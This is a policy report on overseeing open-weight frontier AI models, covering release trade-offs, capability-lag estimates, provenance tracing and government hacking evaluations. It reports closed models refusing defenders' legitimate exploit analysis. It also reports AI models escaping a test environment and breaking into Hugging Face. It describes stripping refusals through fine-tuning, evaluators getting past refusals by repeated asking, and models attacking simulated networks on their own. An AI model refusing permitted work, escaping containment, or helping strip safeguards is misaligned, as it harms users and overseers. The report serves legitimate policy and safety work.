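# Government capacity to oversee open-weight frontier AI models

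## What a government loses when model weights are published

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The resulting file contains what the model has learned, and anyone who has it can run the model without the developer.

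Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer closed models, whose weights they keep private while customers send requests to the model over the internet. Other developers post the weights for download, usually on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and these are called open-weight models. A government worried about a closed model only has to deal with one company, which controls every copy, but after an open-weight release the developer controls only its own copy.

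Most published models are too small to raise the question of what a government loses. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for treating advanced open-weight models as a separate category, and this section likewise focuses on frontier models, those at or near the highest ability available at the time.

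### Running and changing a downloaded model

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it, copy it, build it into a product or study its weights directly. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest set of new examples. A law firm can use fine-tuning to teach a model legal drafting, and the same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

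The largest models are much harder to handle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even at a quarter of that precision they need 1.4 terabytes, far beyond a home computer, as the technology reporter 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that misuse of the very largest models would come mainly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which itself publishes large open-weight models. The hardware requirement is a real barrier, but a cloud account lowers it, and once one person has stripped a model's safeguards, others can download the stripped version.

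"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that permits nearly any use. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and an account of the training data, which developers rarely provide. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium did release weights, data and training code together. The EU's AI Act uses only parts of the open-source software definition, as Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*.

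### The controls that end at release

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, chiefly a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others, which filter inputs and outputs and check who is using the model, run on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them or can leave them out. The refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them, and sometimes even that isn't necessary. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

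The first loss is monitoring. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, where the company can log it and look for patterns of abuse. Customers can use Amazon's open-weight model Ergo through the company's cloud service Bedrock or download it and run it on their own hardware, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Amazon is in a position to see the traffic on Bedrock, but a copy on a customer's server sends nothing back. Tse and colleagues add that the developer then cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. An investigator who asks the company for records of that use will find that it has none. Labels on AI-made text and images also become less reliable, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

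People who download the weights can't be banned, because they have no account to close. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it requires finding the person who broke it.

A less obvious loss is the ability to repair a model after release. If someone discovers a trick that defeats a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the system on its own servers, and all its customers get the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. People who want the flaw will keep the old version, and many others will never hear of the new one. Weaknesses in a base model can also pass to the models built on it. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. Fine-tuning can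 also create new weaknesses by accident, since training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

The last control a government loses is the ability to have a model withdrawn. A company can switch off a closed model, by its own choice or on a government's order. Hugging Face can delete an open-weight model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such removals with stopping many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed about 410,000 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 within a month of its release on 4 September 2026. That figure overstates the number of separate holders, since one user may download a file many times, but a recall would fail if even a few of them kept their copies.

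A developer therefore cannot close a model again after publishing its weights. Waiting means that everyone who would have used the model goes without it in the meantime, but the developer can still choose whether to publish.

### The benefits of openness

The benefits come from the same fact as the losses: the user, and no longer the developer, controls the copy.

Privacy is the clearest case, because an organisation with sensitive records can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending any data back to the supplier. The model can also work without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that even a good connection may be too slow for a vehicle or a rescue drone, because the trip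 to a data centre and back takes tens of milliseconds.

Developers can adapt models for people whom large suppliers have little commercial reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Other developers fine-tune general models for minority languages or medical note-taking. They can afford this because someone else paid for the original training.

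Open models compete with closed ones on price. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens for the model, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which has roughly similar scores. List prices make open models look somewhat cheaper than they are, because a firm that runs its own copy must also pay for machines and for people to maintain them. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and infrastructure cost was developers' most common complaint.

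Open weights also give users independence from the supplier, who can alter or retire a closed model or refuse a customer's request. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff first turned to Anthropic's Claude models to help reconstruct the attack. According to Brookings, those models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. The staff finished the analysis with a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. The victim in this case needed a model without those safeguards, but one incident doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

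Outside research gains the most from published weights, and the government benefits from it too. Some research into the internal workings of models is impossible through a supplier's interface. With the weights, a university or a public testing body can check a developer's claims without asking permission, attack the model with the tools a criminal would use, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. Criminals can also study the weights, and the methods they learn for breaking an open model sometimes work on similar closed ones.

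### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the usual measure of the danger a release adds. It is the harm expected if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm expected anyway from closed models, search engines, textbooks and earlier open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that the research at the time was insufficient to estimate it. The US government's 2024 report on open weights likewise found no case yet for restrictions. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

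People who agree on the measure still disagree on the answer, largely because the result depends on the baseline. A frontier model adds a great deal compared with a search engine, but it may add almost nothing compared with an open model released last month. How much an open model adds compared with closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Bateman and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers applied these safeguards unevenly and out of public view. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. An attacker gains less from an open model when closed models are poorly protected, but still gains something, because a closed model's developer may notice the attempts and close the account.

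In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This shows that the model can produce such attacks, but estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing whether a closed model would have done the same work for a criminal, how soon its developer would have intervened, and what a human specialist would have charged. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

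Even with better data, a government that compares each release only with the one before can miss how small increases in marginal risk add up. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise some risk by 5% over the previous release. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A government that uses marginal risk therefore also needs to compare each release with a fixed baseline.

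### Who publishes the strongest open models

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and Ergo was the best American one, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka put Kimi about three months behind closed models and Ergo about six. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December and reported in its announcement (Amazon, 2026) that Ergo beat Kimi on Amazon's private tests but lost to it on eight of nine public ones. Europe's main open-weight model is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights and was made by the French company Mistral. On 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) covered its release in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

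China's lead in open models extends beyond Moonshot. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside Moonshot's among the most capable. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that US organisations published between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. For the US, UK and EU, the developer of the strongest open model is therefore usually a foreign company, while the people who download, host and use it may be within their borders.

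### Five tasks of oversight

Oversight of such models comes down to five tasks, which call for different tools and fall at different times.

1. Notice the model. Officials have to learn that a capable model exists or is about to appear, ideally before anyone can download it.
2. Test it. That includes testing what it can do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards.
3. Decide on release. Someone must judge whether publication is acceptable and on what conditions. Where the law gives the government no say, the developer decides alone.
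4. Act on those who distribute it. Websites that store the weights and cloud companies that run the model for others remain within reach after release, at least when they operate in the country.
5. Respond to harm. When someone misuses a copy, the authorities must find out what happened, limit the damage and warn other likely targets.

Each task draws on technical, legal and staffing capacity. Technical capacity means equipment and methods, such as the simulated company networks on which UK AISI measures how far a model can carry an attack by itself. Legal capacity includes the power to order a website to take a model down; without it, officials can only ask. Staffing capacity means people with the right skills, such as UK AISI's Model Transparency team, some of whose research requires direct access to weights. A government can have one kind of capacity without the others; UK AISI, for example,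 has the networks and the researchers but no regulatory powers.

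## Tracking open models and their distance from the frontier

Officials have to watch closed models as well as open ones to notice a dangerous open model in time, because an open model usually matches the best closed one some months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights in July 2024. Its *Recommendations* chapter advised against restrictions for the time being and proposed a monitoring system that would show the government when to reconsider.

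### NTIA's monitoring plan

The plan has three steps. Officials collect evidence about what open and closed models can do and how people use them. They compare that evidence with set thresholds. When a model crosses a threshold, they consider restricting access to the weights or intervening elsewhere, for example by controlling the physical materials needed to build a weapon.

Most of the preparation is in setting the thresholds. NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, and to give each at least one indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. The suggested indicators include technical ones, such as whether an AI agent can manipulate its surroundings, and social ones, such as how widely people have adopted a system. For hacking, the indicator might be the best open model's score on a test of whether it can build working attacks. The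 threshold might be the score at which closed models first became useful to criminals, and the response might be a warning to software companies to ship fixes faster.

NTIA emphasized leading indicators, which show what open models will be able to do but can't do yet. Restrictions work best before any open model has an ability, so an indicator that changes only after release comes too late. Closed models are the obvious leading indicator, so NTIA recommended audits of closed models that are more capable than the best open ones, and wanted the government to require these audits where it had the authority. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway".

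The agency also found that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. The government would need technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter said it would also need secure storage for companies' data. The chapter warned that monitoring would be expensive and would burden smaller companies, and that if officials did it badly, it could use up public money without reducing risk much.

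The US has since put much of the first step in place. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. The assessment is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release on 16 June. CAISI was faster with the next version, GLM-5.3, publishing its findings on 17 September, 13 days after release.

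The second step is less developed. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI compared the model with others but did not say what score would prompt the government to respond. The government has also lost one source of evidence. In 2024 NTIA could point to an executive order that required developers of certain models to report safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Measuring the lag

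Capability lag measures how long governments have between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open model matching it. To calculate it, researchers take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to a general index of hard tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

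UK AISI did the same for hacking in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February, 131 days (4.3 months) before GLM-5.2. On a long simulated attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, 204 days (just under seven months) before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

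The upper figure is less certain than the lower one because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model that stalls in a network may also lack hacking skill or just be bad at following a long plan. The range describes the best open model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so it trailed there by at least seven months.

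An official who has results from many tests needs a way to combine them. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Solving a hard task counts as evidence of high ability, and models can be compared even if they didn't all take the same tests. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves it about 91% of the time.

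CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 sets of tests and 35 models. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as AISI had also found on short tasks.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI publishes the best-known general estimate. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. AISI, however, found that the gap had narrowed over roughly the same period.

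Epoch's index covers general ability, while AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. Epoch later made an index for hacking alone, and the result was closer to AISI's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
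|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

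Subject matter can't fully explain this, because CAISI found the reverse pattern for GLM-5.2, which had a longer lag overall than on hacking. The choice of tests also matters. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memory. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had been similarly tuned to the tests. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the CAISI result is a reason to take his suspicion seriously. A government that relies only on public tests may think open models are closer to the frontier than they are.

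The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at about three months in December, but it had been 64 days when the weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Raschka's figures for individual releases since 2024 include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no steady trend.

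Mozilla measured the lag by the length of task that models can complete, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. But Epoch found the gap widening slightly, which suggests that governments shouldn't plan on this and would do better to prepare for a lag of anywhere from two to seven months.

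### When the lag misleads

A lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the frontier is in ability. It measures the time between an open model and the closed model it matches, so it leaves out everything closed developers have released since that closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, with a lag of about four months on AISI's short tasks and CAISI's hacking scale. But on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, CAISI scored it at 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

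AISI cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. Open models soon got closer, with Kimi K3 scoring 32% on the same test in CAISI's evaluation. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do. They work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, and models with the same kind of ability may still score differently. Still, defenders had only about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open model with this ability.

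Weak testing can make officials think they have more time to prepare than they do, because an open model that scores too low gets matched with an older closed model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, retries or extra training. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Small details can also affect scores. CAISI used an answer format supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. A criminal who spends weeks on one attack may get more out of the model than the testers did.

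The closed model's release date is also a late starting point for measuring the lag. As Raschka notes, a developer may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private. A government that tests closed models before release can start preparing then, which gives it more time than the published lag. One that waits for public releases has to fit its testing, decisions and warnings into that lag.

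### Estimating training compute

Officials also need a quick way to decide which of the many new models to test. NTIA suggested using the amount of computing that went into training as a first filter, and some laws use it as a threshold. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If the developer hasn't disclosed the total, an official can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

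For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The formula counts active weights because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active. With 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. An official who used all 235 billion weights would get a figure more than ten times too high.

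The files published with an open model normally reveal the number of active weights but not the number of training tokens. If the developer doesn't disclose the token count, an official has to guess it from similar models. For a model with 55 billion active weights, the size of Amazon's Ergo, a guess of between 20 and 60 trillion tokens gives between 6.6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ falls inside that range, so the estimate would give an official a reason to ask the developer for the real number but wouldn't show whether the model exceeds the threshold. The formula also leaves out failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data, and it fits later stages of training poorly.

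Compute is a weak guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scores 147. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later, and better methods let developers get similar ability from less compute.

Some dangerous models are so small that tracking compute or general ability would miss them. NTIA gave the example of Evo, a model with about 7 billion weights that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Some other biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights. NTIA also noted that people make sexual abuse images of children with image models of under 10 billion weights. A ranking of the most capable general models would include none of these, so a government has to monitor fields such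 as biology and image generation separately.

The abilities of general models also reach smaller models over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs too much hardware to run on a home computer, but a model with the same ability may well run on one by late 2027.

### Tracing modified copies

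Lag studies and compute estimates cover the model the developer published. Others then publish modified versions, some with refusals removed or new skills added. NTIA listed adoption among the factors to monitor but recommended no method for tracing copies.

Download counts are the easiest evidence to get. They show roughly which models people want, and a sudden rise for a modified version is a reason to examine it. But repeat downloads inflate the counts, and a single download can hide many users, since a company can download a model once and give it to thousands of employees. The counts also leave out copies that people get from other websites or share with each other.

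The next source is the ancestry that uploaders declare. Someone who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face can name the original on the model's page and state whether the new version is fine-tuned, compressed or merged from several models. Officials can easily assemble these declarations into a family tree. If a flaw turns up in the original, the tree shows which descendants to check. Most uploaders have no reason to lie, since the name of a well-known parent attracts users. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the original or name a different one.

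For undeclared copies, investigators have to examine the model itself. If they have the file, they can compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant stays much closer to its parent than two separately trained models are to each other. Someone can disguise the match by rearranging the model's internal parts without changing its behaviour, so a good comparison has to allow for this. A developer can also plant a marker before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, but this requires the developer's cooperation, and further training may erase the marker.

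Investigators who don't have the file can compare what the models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave the same prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models. They classed the suspect as a descendant if it agreed with the possible parent significantly more often than the unrelated models did. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those identified as descendants were correctly identified, and the method found 80% to 90% of all the descendants.

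Those error rates are low enough to produce leads but too high to prove a case, and matches would probably be less reliable in a large search. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from a dangerous one. A test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would produce 85 correct matches and 99 false ones. The models in the study had at most 4 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

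Comparing outputs works on any model that investigators can send prompts to, including a commercial service that doesn't disclose what it runs. Investigators can't use it on copies on private computers. To examine those, the authorities would need to seize the machine or get the file from someone who has it.

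## Testing an open model: equipment, methods and results

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. Two government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, reported on the model four days before that deadline in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's schedule let them test the model before anyone could download it. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only after its weights were public.

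The assessment covered only hacking and relied on two tests. ExploitBench measures one very difficult skill, and "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, measures whether a model can complete a long attack.

### ExploitBench

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains 41 tasks built from flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google has fixed all of these flaws. The model gets the fix, V8's source code and a set of debugging tools, and has to work out how to attack a browser that hasn't had the update. Criminals do the same after a software company releases a fix.

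Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead check for 16 separate abilities, which they group into five stages:

1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of V8.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the browser.
3. It gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an area designed to contain attacks.
4. It escapes the sandbox and can read or write memory elsewhere in the program.
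5. It takes over the program and runs code of the attacker's choosing, which security specialists call arbitrary code execution.

A program does the grading, so the results don't depend on the model's own account of what it achieved. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader hides a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader repeats this test three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit has to pass every time. The model gets three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action.

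In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the last stage on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models they tested did so in the standard set-up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the flaws but got no further on any.

### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. It has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

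In the runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, the model uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. It has to explore the network, steal login details, move from one computer to another and take programs apart to see how they work. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the software condenses the earlier parts as it goes. The testers record how many steps the model completes.

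### Results for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, but was well behind the leading American models. The figures in the table are from UK AISI and CAISI, except the American models' ExploitBench average, which is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws with full code execution | Average step reached on The Last Ones |
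|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any takeovers, so the score must include partial progress. Small differences in score may mean little. CAISI's earlier score for GLM-5.2 was 21%, three points lower than its later score for the same model.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

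One success in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The average step reached is more reliable because every run contributes to it. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

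Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares Kimi K3 with versions that ordinary customers can't use. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the public version of a closed model would see a smaller gap than the table shows, because the closed model's safeguards would block some of the work.

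Kimi K3's coding scores would have given officials a poor idea of its hacking ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder offered a possible explanation for the mismatch between coding and hacking ability. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable's answers, which would contain few examples of hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. This explanation is speculative, but the mismatch is a good reason to test dangerous abilities directly.

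CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek, which helps show how fast these models are improving. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. That evaluation also covered software engineering and science, so it was broader than the Kimi K3 assessment.

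### Why the assessment was preliminary

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary because they had run only some of their hacking tests. They attributed this to the way Kimi K3 was hosted but gave no details. CAISI normally estimates a model's overall hacking ability from several sets of tests. For Kimi K3 it had only results from ExploitBench, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

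Testing through someone else's service has several drawbacks. The company that runs the service can see the test questions, and a developer could use them to train its next model. The company can also limit the number of requests or add filters that won't be there when the weights are released. Testers can't be sure that the published weights match the model they tested unless they repeat some of the tests after release.

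Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced. UK AISI had planned to give the model the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were available. Those tests include the 70 short tasks, of which 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience and eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it was still preliminary and based on the same two tests as before.

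### The December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI published results for Kimi K3's successor on 8 December, 34 days after its weights came out. By then, AISI had built three new ranges with stronger security. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model performed about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to show that either model is better. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none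 of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it or trick it into cooperating.

UK AISI needed new ranges because the best models were completing the old ones. It had found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three. Once the best models regularly complete a range, it is of little use for comparing them, so a testing body has to keep building harder ones.

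Active defenders would make ranges more realistic. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommended including them and warned that models might soon master ranges without them. The December ranges still had no human defenders, and UK AISI cautioned that success on those ranges didn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

### Getting a model's full ability

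Elicitation can change a result considerably. Lee and Brumley repeated ExploitBench with software that prompted models to keep going when, for example, they had gone 50 turns without submitting anything or tried to stop early. With this software, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures cut short about three times as many of its runs.

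GPT-5.5 managed a full takeover only when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Codex also reduced the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Using the same set-up for every model makes the comparison fair, but it can lead testers to underestimate a particular model. A government that wants to know the worst a model could do should try several set-ups, including the developer's own.

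Testers may mistake a software problem for a lack of hacking skill if they overlook either of two technical quirks of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI instructs users to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn, along with its answers. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model, warns that the model sometimes writes a command in the wrong format, and recommends checking for this and trying again.

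The token limit also affects how well a model performs. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the computing used during a run improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If that continues, going from 100 million tokens to a billion would help a model as much as going from 10 million to 100 million did. An attacker with a large enough budget could therefore get further than the tests suggest.

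Once the weights are public, testers can also train the model further, as an attacker might. That requires running their own copy.

### Hardware for running Kimi K3

Running a large model requires accelerators, which are specialised chips with their own fast memory. The model's weights normally have to fit in the chips' combined memory, so the size of the weights gives a first estimate of how much hardware is needed.

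Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as Kimi K3.1 Pro. At one byte each, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot AI published them in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits (half a byte) per weight plus a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, for a total of about 1.5 terabytes.

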